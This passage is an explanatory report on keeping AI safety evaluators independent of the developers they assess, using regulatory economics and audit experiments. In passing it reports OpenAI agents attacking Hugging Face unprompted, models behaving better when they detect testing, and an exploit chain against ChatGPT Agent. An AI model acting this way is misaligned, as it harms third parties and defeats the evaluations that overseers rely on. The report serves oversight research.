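# Organisational design to keep AI safety evaluators independent of the developers they assess

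## How developers can put pressure on the people who evaluate them

AI safety evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who test its models or review its safety practices, and report what they find. Most of their work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a small number of companies (the developers) build. An evaluator may check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it works against its developer's intentions, and whether its safeguards work.

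Evaluators depend on the companies they assess. The developer owns the model and its training records, and employs the people who know both. It often decides what outsiders may see and publish, and sometimes it pays for the evaluation. An evaluating body has little power over any of this, but it can choose how to organise its own staff. It can assign a separate team to each developer, rotate people between developers every few years, separate those who advise a developer from those who judge it, or have a second assessor repeat the work. Auditors and inspectors in other industries have long used such arrangements. Nobody appears to have run a trial of them on AI evaluators, so judging whether they would protect a finding requires first identifying what the pressure consists of, then reasoning from other fields.

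### The evaluators and whom they serve

Several of the best-known evaluators are small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies what models can do and how they misbehave. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model could covertly work against its developer, and Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biological risk. Commercial evaluators include Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

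It is not entirely clear whom these evaluators work for. UK AISI's mission is to inform governments, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists both independent verification of companies' claims and help to developers from a "constructive partner" among the benefits of outside evaluation. CAISI's work with OpenAI likewise produced a damaging finding and gave the company free help with a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a further attack that succeeded about half the time.

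*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying skills or staff the developer lacks. An assessor in the third role is closer to a contractor than to a judge. At OpenAI, Goodfire's primary audience is the company's own researchers.

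The question of whom evaluators serve became more pressing in September 2026, when embedded evaluation became prominent. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, whereas earlier evaluators mostly tested models that the company gave them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. He asked every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents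 and examine training as well as finished models. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Six METR staff had moved into Anthropic by mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Also in November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators become a principle of American AI legislation.

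### Undue influence, capture and familiarity

Undue influence is pressure or inducement by a developer that changes a finding for reasons other than evidence, such as when an evaluator softens one paragraph to keep a contract. Capture is a lasting state in which an evaluator's judgements serve the developer it assesses rather than the public it reports to. Over some years, for example, an evaluator may stop running the tests that the developer dislikes. By then the developer may no longer need to apply pressure.

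Evaluators' findings can also shift without any deliberate pressure from the developer. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) describes how Anthropic has given METR's team desks and company laptops, and how its employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This closeness makes embedded evaluation informative, but it is also how evaluators pick up the developer's assumptions about which risks are serious and which explanations are good enough. Evaluators who have absorbed these assumptions will sincerely deny it. Familiarity and deliberate pressure therefore need different remedies. Removing a developer's veto from a contract does not stop evaluators from becoming friends with its staff. Moving an evaluator to another company may end those friendships, but it does not address a developer's threat to end the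 whole arrangement.

Both can produce leniency, the measurable gap between what an evaluator reports and what an uninfluenced evaluator would report on the same evidence. The evidence must be the same because an insider may honestly reach a milder verdict after seeing safeguards that an outsider could not see. A mild report alone is therefore not proof of leniency.

### The channels of pressure

Developers can put pressure on individual evaluators through what each person stands to gain or lose, such as a post, a friendship or a future job. They can also put pressure on an organisation through what it stands to lose as a whole, and managers pass that pressure down to staff regardless of their team. Rearranging staff can change how much one person has at stake with one developer, but by itself it doesn't change what the organisation has at stake. It is therefore useful to identify whether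 each channel of pressure acts on individuals or on the organisation.

Control over access is the first source of pressure, because an evaluator without access has little to evaluate. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. A trial period with a new partner is reasonable, but this one gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, whatever the company intends, because Anthropic will decide whether to grant more access after it has read SecureBio's assessment.

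Developers can put pressure on an evaluation organisation by withholding their consent, and the pressure is stronger when more of the organisation's work needs that consent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that also reviews developers' work, says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome to Redwood but would not threaten its existence. It would threaten the existence of an organisation that does only embedded evaluation. More than 200 scholars and researchers have signed an open letter to ask for broad access and for protection of auditors against sanctions by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

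Developers can also put pressure on evaluators that they pay. A reader of Shlegeris's post cited Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen, in the reader's telling, stayed quiet about fraud because the energy company was too big a client to lose. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Payment mainly puts pressure on the organisation, which signs the contract and would lose the revenue, but it also affects individuals when a single client's fees cover their salaries. An evaluator that refuses the money avoids this pressure but still depends on the developer for access.

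A developer with control over publication can influence how a finding is reported after the evaluator has made it. Mowshowitz relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and stated in its published account that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been removed. Anthropic had used a redaction right, a contractual power to remove stated kinds of information from a report. Redaction is not always undue influence, since some of this information would help competitors or attackers. But a trade secret can also be the fact a reader needs to judge a risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This pressure falls most directly on the evaluator's organisation, because it is bound by the agreement. Individual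 evaluators may feel it earlier, while drafting, and leave out sentences they expect to have to defend.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team too, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A veto over named people extends the pressure from the evaluating organisation to its individual staff. If a developer refuses to accept a researcher known for harsh reports, her colleagues will infer that harsh reports could keep them off future teams. A developer can also pick an evaluator with mild views at the outset, and then it has no need to influence anyone. Every member of the team may report exactly what they believe, and no later staffing arrangement will correct the choice.

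The prospect of a job can influence individual evaluators. Developers employ people with the same skills, so an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it now, even if nobody has mentioned a job. The coverage of the autumn 2026 agreements cited here reports no job offer to an individual evaluator. The closest reported case involves a whole firm: according to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The usual remedy for individuals is a cooling-off period, during which a person who has assessed a company may not take a job there, or may not work for or on another specified company, such as a rival. This can keep an evaluator from joining the company she has just assessed, but it doesn't address an offer to buy her employer.

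Finally, evaluators depend on developers for information. Apollo Research writes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team may talk freely only with pre-approved OpenAI employees, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the same report that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

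Time limits make evaluators more dependent on the developer for information. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in all, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents because there was too much material to read. Evaluators can't avoid this dependence by testing the model only from outside. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need deeper access because some models can tell a test from real use and behave better when tested. The evaluating organisation needs the developer's documents and systems, and each of its staff needs particular engineers to keep answering questions, which gives them a personal reason to stay on good terms with those engineers.

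### Ways to arrange the staff

Shlegeris divides evaluation into fact generation, such as testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and evidence analysis, which means weighing the available facts to reach a conclusion about risk. METR and UK AISI generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation should necessarily do both, because the skills differ and he expects most of the important facts to come from the developer anyway.

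His argument for separating testing from analysis concerns skill, but the separation can also help independence, because the people who spend months among a developer's engineers running tests need not be the people who write the verdict. If the facts have been softened before they reach the analysts, or the developer supplied most of them, the analysts' distance from the developer protects only the writing of the verdict.

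Shlegeris sorts assessments along several other axes:

- whether the conclusion rests on private facts that the report leaves out, and whether those secrets belong to the company or to the assessor;
- whether the assessor marks a developer down for refusing access or gives a best guess;
- whether the question is about present risk or about preparedness for later risk;
- how easily readers can compare one developer with another;
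- whether the assessor reviews someone else's report or produces its own.

Marking developers down for secrecy gives them a reason to disclose more, but it makes the ratings less credible. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, rated Google poorly on security partly because Google disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less useful. Making companies easy to compare pushes all of them to do better, but it also makes each of them warier of sharing information with the assessor.

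The designs that an evaluating body could adopt are these:

| Design | Arrangement | What it is meant to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Staff work on one developer only | The reach of one developer's pressure into work on its rivals |
| Pooled staff | Staff work on several developers | The importance of any one developer to a person's career |
| Rotation | Staff move to a different developer after a fixed period | Familiarity, and the hope of a job |
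| Functional split | Staff with different tasks work separately, for example advisers and assessors | The wish to please a client |
| Information wall | A rule stops one group from seeing what another group in the same body knows | The spread of one group's dealings into another's judgement |
| Second review, or back-check | A second assessor independently repeats a case and checks the first result | Leniency in the first assessment, whatever its cause |

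An evaluation body can combine several of these measures, though some conflict. Dedicated staff get to know one company well, and pooling or rotating staff loses some of that knowledge. Expertise is also a reason to pool staff. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather scarce skills in one place and use them across many developers, if such reviews become normal practice. A back-check by colleagues in the same body is more likely to catch one person's leniency than the whole organisation's, because both assessors work for a body that could lose its access to the developer.

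Developers are already shaping how evaluators organise their staff, for reasons of secrecy. METR's embedded team at Anthropic works behind an information wall, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work, Clubic reports. Reuters reported that evaluators and developers were discussing a rule that would bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That rule would turn embedded staff into something close to dedicated teams, which could strengthen or weaken their independence. It would keep one developer's pressure away from evaluators embedded at its rivals, but each embedded evaluator would depend on good relations with a single company.

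## What economic theory predicts when evaluation staff are divided

Since the 1980s, economists have studied a problem much like the evaluator's, in which a government sends an inspector to learn something about a company that would rather the inspector kept quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a principal who wants information, a supervisor who may find it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. Tirole argued that members of an organisation can form coalitions against the principal, and that these coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information they pass on.

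In AI evaluation, the evaluator is the supervisor, the developer is the agent, and the principal is whoever relies on the evaluator's report, such as a government or the public. None of the economic papers cited here is about AI, so applying them to evaluators is an inference.

### What silence is worth

*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000) presents a simple version of the model later published in *Separation of Powers and Development* (Laffont and Meleu 2001). A government buys a public service from a monopoly whose cost per unit is either high or low, and only the company knows which. A low-cost company can claim to have high costs and keep the difference as profit, which economists call an information rent. The government hires a regulator, who sometimes finds proof that costs are low and sometimes finds nothing. The company loses its rent if she reports the proof, so it can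 offer her a share of the rent to hide it.

The regulator in this model can hide proof but can't forge it. She also has no money of her own, so the government can't fine her and has to reward her for reporting. The reward keeps her honest if

reward ≥ *k* × stake

where the stake is what the company gains from her silence and *k* is the share of it that reaches her. If *k* is 1, the company can pass on a favour without any loss. If *k* is 0, no favour gets through and she behaves as though she cared only about the public. Controls on corruption lower *k*, and so does any difficulty in paying with money.

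Suppose that a developer would gain 100 from suppressing a finding, in whatever unit, and that half of any favour reaches the evaluator. Yielding is then worth up to 50 to her, so she needs a reward of at least 50 for reporting. An evaluating body could instead punish her for hiding the finding. She may not get caught, so what counts is her expected loss:

probability of detection × penalty > *k* × stake

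If the body would detect a hidden finding with probability 0.2, the penalty must exceed 250 to outweigh a favour worth 50, because 0.2 × 250 is 50. If a second review raises the probability to 0.6, the penalty need only exceed about 83. These figures assume that the evaluator keeps the developer's favour even when she is caught. If the favour is a job offer that would be withdrawn if she were caught, the thresholds fall to 200 and about 33.

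The second review matters because an evaluating body can impose only limited penalties on its staff. It can dismiss someone and damage her reputation, but if the most she can lose is worth 100 to her, no penalty will deter her until the probability of detection passes 0.5. Rewards work in Laffont's model because nobody can forge proof of low costs. But findings about AI models depend partly on judgement, so a bonus for every damaging finding would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

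The condition doesn't apply to an evaluator who has come to sincerely share the developer's view of a risk through working closely with its staff, because she isn't weighing a favour against a penalty. A second reviewer who hasn't spent months with those staff might still disagree with her.

### Smaller stakes and tests that nobody runs

An evaluating body can also try to reduce what the developer stands to gain. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) finds that the best response to possible capture is to reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. If the developer's stake in the example falls from 100 to 40, the penalty needed at a detection probability of 0.2 falls from 250 to 100. A developer has a much stronger motive to suppress a damaging finding if that finding alone blocks a model's release than if it triggers an extra safeguard.

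Lower stakes also have a drawback. In Laffont's model, the government has to reward the regulator in proportion to the company's rent, so it reduces the rent by buying less from any company that claims high costs. This leaves consumers and the company worse off, and only the regulator gains. Similarly, an AI safety finding with mild consequences may do little to protect the public.

A developer may also try to prevent the evaluator from making the finding at all. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. They show that the principal can ignore the earlier kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This condition doesn't hold for much of AI evaluation, since a careful test for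 a rare kind of misbehaviour can take weeks and find nothing.

A second reviewer who back-checks an evaluation needs to choose some tests herself and have enough access to run them. If she only reads the first evaluator's files, she may catch a result that the evaluator left out of the report, but she won't see what other tests would have found.

### Two supervisors for one company

The best-known argument for dividing supervisors comes from Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. They show that when no regulator can be trusted to serve the public, splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can reduce each one's scope for harmful deals. Their result holds when the regulators offer the company side deals that it would accept whatever its private characteristics.

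In Laffont's version with two regulators, each has one source of information about the same company. Each must decide whether to offer the company a deal to conceal evidence before she knows what the other has found. If one regulator has already reported the proof, the company has no secret left to protect and will reject the other's offer.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and two independent tests each have a 0.6 chance of finding it. An evaluator who runs both has a 0.84 chance of finding the ability. She needs a reward of 50 each time she does, so keeping her honest costs the principal 42 on average. If two evaluators run one test each, an evaluator who finds the ability knows there is a 0.6 chance that her colleague has found it too, which would make her silence worthless. Hiding the finding is therefore worth only 0.4 × 50, or 20. The average cost of keeping both evaluators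 honest falls to 24 (2 × 0.6 × 20), although the two tests are as likely to find the ability as before.

The saving from dividing the work between two evaluators comes entirely from cases in which both find the same thing. If their tests always gave the same result, neither could sell its silence to the developer, and keeping them honest would cost nothing. But two identical tests discover no more than one. An evaluating body therefore has to balance overlap, which lets its reviewers check each other, against having them look in different places to find more dangers.

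Both evaluators could still stay silent if each expected the other to stay silent. Laffont shows that the principal can prevent this at no extra cost by paying the full reward only to a regulator who reports something that the other did not. Organisations often do the opposite and assume that a lone critic is probably mistaken. An evaluating body that did this would encourage its staff to wait and see what their colleagues say.

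### When the division breaks down

The saving disappears if the two evaluators can find out what each other knows before they deal with the developer, because they can then coordinate their demands. When both have found the ability, buying off both has to be worthwhile for the developer, so each will ask for half of the 50. When only one has found it, she can ask for the full 50. In the example, the average cost of honesty returns to 42, the same as with a single evaluator. The design therefore needs an information wall between the two evaluators, and both should file their results before discussing them.

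Laffont thinks the major weakness of these arguments is their assumption that separated regulators won't collude with each other. If they collude perfectly, the principal is in effect dealing with a single regulator. He considers perfect collusion unlikely when each regulator has information that the other lacks, because this makes deals harder to strike. But he warns against having supervisors check each other, since they can easily trade favours. So if one evaluator back-checks her colleague's work on OpenAI in March, the colleague shouldn't back-check her work on Anthropic in April.

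Specialisation may also make collusion easier. Laffont cites an earlier argument that a company can pass favours more cheaply to a regulator who specialises in it, which means a higher *k*. In the example, splitting the tests remains cheaper than using one evaluator until *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.875, so specialisation would have to make favours much easier to pass before it cancelled the benefit. This threshold depends heavily on how often both tests succeed, because splitting them saves less when that happens less often.

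### Separate tasks and honest mistakes

Dividing staff can also make them search harder. Laffont describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an investigator's reward depends on the decision that follows from her work. Once she has found evidence for one option, she has no reason to look for evidence against it, because the two would cancel out and leave her without a reward. Assigning each side to a different investigator avoids this problem. An evaluating body could ask one team to build the case that a model is unsafe and another to build the case that its safeguards are adequate. This functional split differs from separating advisers from assessors, but it too fails if the teams privately agree to go easy on each other.

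A second review also catches honest mistakes, and here it matters how the body combines two verdicts. Laffont uses a model by Sah and Stiglitz to compare a system in which both reviewers must approve a project with one in which either can approve it. Suppose that a reviewer clears a dangerous model with probability 0.2 and wrongly rejects a safe one with probability 0.1:

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared |
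|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must clear the model | 4% | 81% |
| Either reviewer can clear the model | 36% | 99% |

Requiring both approvals is better when bad projects are common and mistakes do great damage, and Laffont thinks this favours the rule for public health and security. However, the stricter rule holds back almost a fifth of safe models. The table's percentages also hold only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. Colleagues who trained together and use the same tests are likely to miss the same dangers, so a second verdict from the same office will add less than the table shows.

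### The cost of coordination

Separate supervisors may duplicate work, leave gaps between their tasks or reach incompatible conclusions. Laffont discusses whether a country should have one regulator for both gas and electricity, since what happens in one market affects the other. Having two regulators makes them easier to motivate but harder to coordinate. He says we need empirical evidence, not just theory, to tell which effect is larger.

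Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, also finds a drawback to separation. In his model, two regulators deal with the same company one after the other. The outcome is less efficient than with a single regulator, although the company keeps less of its information rent (the profit it earns from knowing more than the regulators). The model's case for separation rests on governments' limited ability to commit to a policy.

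Economists disagree about whether supervisors should have less discretion. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that an organisation can prevent collusion between middle managers and line workers by giving the managers more discretion, provided that the collusion harms the organisation and takes place under asymmetric information. A body that responds to every risk of influence by prescribing its evaluators' tests in detail could therefore make collusion worse, and would also make the tests easier for a developer to anticipate.

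A shortage of skilled people also makes it harder to divide staff. Laffont thought that separation was especially valuable in developing countries but also especially hard to carry out there, because trained regulators were scarce. He advised these countries to begin with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries, build up expertise, and divide the work later. Small AI evaluators face a similar choice. If a body with six people who can analyse a model's training records split them into two groups of three, perhaps neither group could do the job properly.

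### Why a dedicated team is a different case

Laffont and Martimort's result does not support dedicated teams as such, because it concerns dividing the supervision of one company among several regulators. A body with dedicated teams assigns each team to a different developer, so each team still holds everything the body knows about its developer. The team is therefore in the same position as the single regulator with both sources of information in Laffont and Martimort's model, unless someone else independently examines the same developer.

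The nearest theoretical argument for dedicated teams is yardstick competition, in which a principal judges each supervisor by comparison with the others. If one team reports far fewer problems than the others, its managers have a reason to ask why, though the developer it evaluates may simply have safer models. Laffont notes that differences the principal can't observe considerably weaken such comparisons, and AI developers differ in their models, safeguards and openness.

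The effect of dedicated teams on pressure has to be inferred by extending the honest-reporting condition, and is not a published result. The original condition includes only the favour an evaluator gains by hiding a finding, but a developer can also threaten to end her access if she reports it. Suppose a member of a dedicated team would lose 80 if her access ended, because she would have no other work, and a damaging report carries a 50% risk of this. If she reports honestly, her expected loss from losing access is 40, and she also gives up the favour, worth 50. The expected loss from losing access would be a quarter as large if she worked equally on four developers, and zero if her employer guaranteed her an equally good post elsewhere.

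| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest report | Total gain from hiding the finding | Penalty needed if detection is 0.2 | Penalty needed if detection is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team, no other work | 40 | 90 | 450 | 150 |
| Pooled staff, four developers | 10 | 60 | 300 | 100 |
| Dedicated team, guaranteed reassignment | 0 | 50 | 250 | 83 |

The figures are invented, but the order of the rows doesn't depend on them as long as the chance of detection is the same in every row. A dedicated evaluator is the easiest to threaten if losing access also means losing her job, and guaranteed reassignment removes that weakness.

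An evaluator has to be able to believe the guarantee of an equally good post. An evaluating body that works with only one or two developers may have nowhere to move her, and a post that makes no use of her three years of knowledge about one company's systems isn't equally good. The body also has to keep the promise when a report has just ended a partnership, which is when keeping it is hardest. It could make the promise more credible by setting aside money for work that needs no developer's permission, such as designing tests or studying models that anyone can download.

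The chance of catching evaluators who leave something out will often differ too. Members of a dedicated team know their developer better than pooled staff would, so they should find more. For the same reason, hardly anyone else in the organisation can tell when they omit a finding. If the chance of detection falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty needed to deter omissions by a dedicated team with guaranteed reassignment rises from 250 to 500, compared with 300 for pooled staff. An information wall around the team, such as the one METR has at Anthropic, lowers the chance further unless a reviewer inside the wall can repeat the team's work.

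Laffont and Tirole similarly conclude, in their work on interest groups, that a group has more power when it benefits from regulation that leaves the principal much less informed than the industry. In an early version of the paper, *The politics of government decision-making*, they also reject the view that the group willing to pay most simply captures the regulator. A developer that wants to hide a danger benefits when its evaluators' managers know little, however much it is prepared to offer.

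Dedicated teams still keep one developer's pressure from affecting evaluations of its rivals. With pooled staff, an evaluator who needs one developer's goodwill may also assess its competitor, and could be tempted to judge that competitor harshly.

Evaluators and developers were discussing a ban on working at two developers at once. Such a ban would make an embedded evaluator more dependent on one company, but her employer could still move her after her access ended. If a cooling-off period extended the ban for a year, the guarantee of reassignment would be worth little during that year unless her employer had other work for her. Whoever imposes such an extended ban to protect secrecy should therefore ensure that someone, preferably not the developer, pays for the waiting time.

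These models also leave out time. Laffont regrets that his analysis is static, with one decision and no history. An evaluator and a developer who deal with each other for years can gradually return favours without ever making an explicit agreement. Staff rotation is meant to interrupt this, and experimenters have tested it in the laboratory.

### When the threat is to the whole organisation

All of these arrangements assume a principal who wants the truth and will reward or protect the person who reports it. For an evaluator's staff, their managers fill that role. A developer can put pressure on those managers by threatening to end its relationship with the organisation, and the managers decide who joins each team, who carries out the second review and what happens to a person whose report causes trouble.

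The developer can then threaten both separated evaluators through the same director, who can delay a report, ask for softer wording or appoint a more sympathetic reviewer. Guaranteed reassignment offers little protection if losing access would close the organisation, because there would be no other post to move to. No internal division of staff removes this kind of threat, and pooling can even spread the fear, since everyone has some work to lose.

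Managers in this position may also be reluctant to divide their staff. Laffont considers a case where voters choose the regulatory system and some of them own shares in the regulated company. When shareholders are the majority, they choose to separate regulators less often than a majority without shares does, because they benefit from the company's rent. An evaluating body whose income or standing depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar reason to prefer weak checks on its own work.

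The remedy has to come from someone the developer can't threaten in the same way. A second evaluating body with its own money and its own right of access would restore the conditions of the two-regulator model, provided the two bodies filed their findings separately. But if both depended on the developer's consent, the developer could threaten them together.

Outsiders with less access can help too. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a companion paper with almost the same title, considers a regulator who may side with the industry, and public hearings at which advocacy groups can try to change the rules she proposes. It compares two pricing mandates for the regulator, and the choice between them depends on how much damage collusion does and how effective these watchdogs are. Watchdogs for AI evaluation would need to see enough evidence to challenge a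 lenient report, and a developer with broad redaction rights can withhold that evidence.

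## What controlled experiments show about assignment, pay and rotation

Economists and psychologists have tested some of these ideas in experiments that varied who chooses and pays an auditor, how often an official deals with the same company, and which side of a sale an adviser works for. None of the subjects were AI evaluators.

### The Gujarat audit trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most informative experiment, a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's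 waste water and chimney gases, and sends its report to the regulator.

Before the trial, Gujarat had several safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluation. The regulator had to recertify every audit team every two years, and it could disqualify firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement.

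The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new arrangement, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
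- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

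The colleges that did the back-checks never audited these factories themselves, so back-checkers and auditors had no chance to take turns going easy on each other. Laffont saw this danger in having supervisors check one another.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The researchers didn't warn those auditors or pass the results to the regulator. The difference between an auditor's reading and the back-check measures leniency directly, and such direct measures are rare in any field.

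For airborne particles, auditors hired by the factories reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also closed nearly 70% of the gap between reported and true pollution levels. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

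In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the new arrangement did not simply attract more honest firms. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be reported as legal under the new arrangement. The same comparison suggests that the gap between audits and back-checks was also smaller, but this result is less certain because it rests on far fewer readings.

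Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour at factories that expected the regulator to act on them.

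### Which part of the package worked

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It does offer some clues:

| Change | What it was meant to do | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stop factories from shopping for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Make pay independent of the report and cover the cost of the work | No direct test; extra income alone can't explain why the same firms reported differently at different factories |
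| Back-checks | Make false reports easier to detect | Tentative: firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at factories that hired them |
| Bonus for accuracy | Reward truthful readings | Not experimental: reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

The evidence that the bonus had an effect depends on nothing else having changed at the start of the second year. Reporting had already improved in the first year, when auditors received the same pay whatever their accuracy, though they may still have expected the regulator to drop them if their readings were badly wrong.

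The evidence for back-checks is especially relevant to AI evaluators because it comes from factories that still chose and paid their own auditors. It suggests that surprise back-checks can improve reporting even then. Duflo and colleagues nevertheless expect back-checks alone to provide weak incentives, since an auditor known for leniency would still win more business. They also think higher pay without monitoring would change little, because auditors could keep the money or pass some of it back to their clients.

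These arguments fit Laffont's condition for honest reporting. Random assignment makes favours harder to arrange, back-checks make detection more likely, and a fee above the market rate gives auditors more to lose.

An evaluating body could copy much of the Gujarat design internally. Its director could assign staff without consulting the developer, pay them the same whatever they find, and have someone else repeat part of their work. In Gujarat, however, people outside the audit firms did these things. A director who fears losing a developer's cooperation can't provide the same protection, and if the developer can veto individual assessors, assignment is no longer random.

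An AI evaluation body would also need to check a much larger share of its work than an audit firm would to have the same effect on each person. At a 20% rate, an audit firm that inspects ten factories a year could expect checks at about two of them, while an evaluator who writes one major report a year would be checked about once in five years.

The arrangement might weaken over time, even in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues measured its effects for only two years and warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air.

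### Rotation in the laboratory

Gujarat's three-year limit was a form of rotation, but false reporting was still common. An audit firm that had to leave one factory still needed another to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helped it with both factories. Researchers have used laboratory bribery games to study rotation without this complication.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) reports a bribery game that students at the University of Bonn played in 1999. Half of them played firms and half played public officials, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the offer. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the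 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to leave the game.

An official who accepted a bribe of 6 talers ended the round with 54 if she decided honestly and 48 if she decided in the firm's favour. If she cared only about her earnings in that round, she would keep the bribe and decide honestly, and a firm that expected this would offer nothing. Bribery therefore requires some trust, which can develop over a long relationship.

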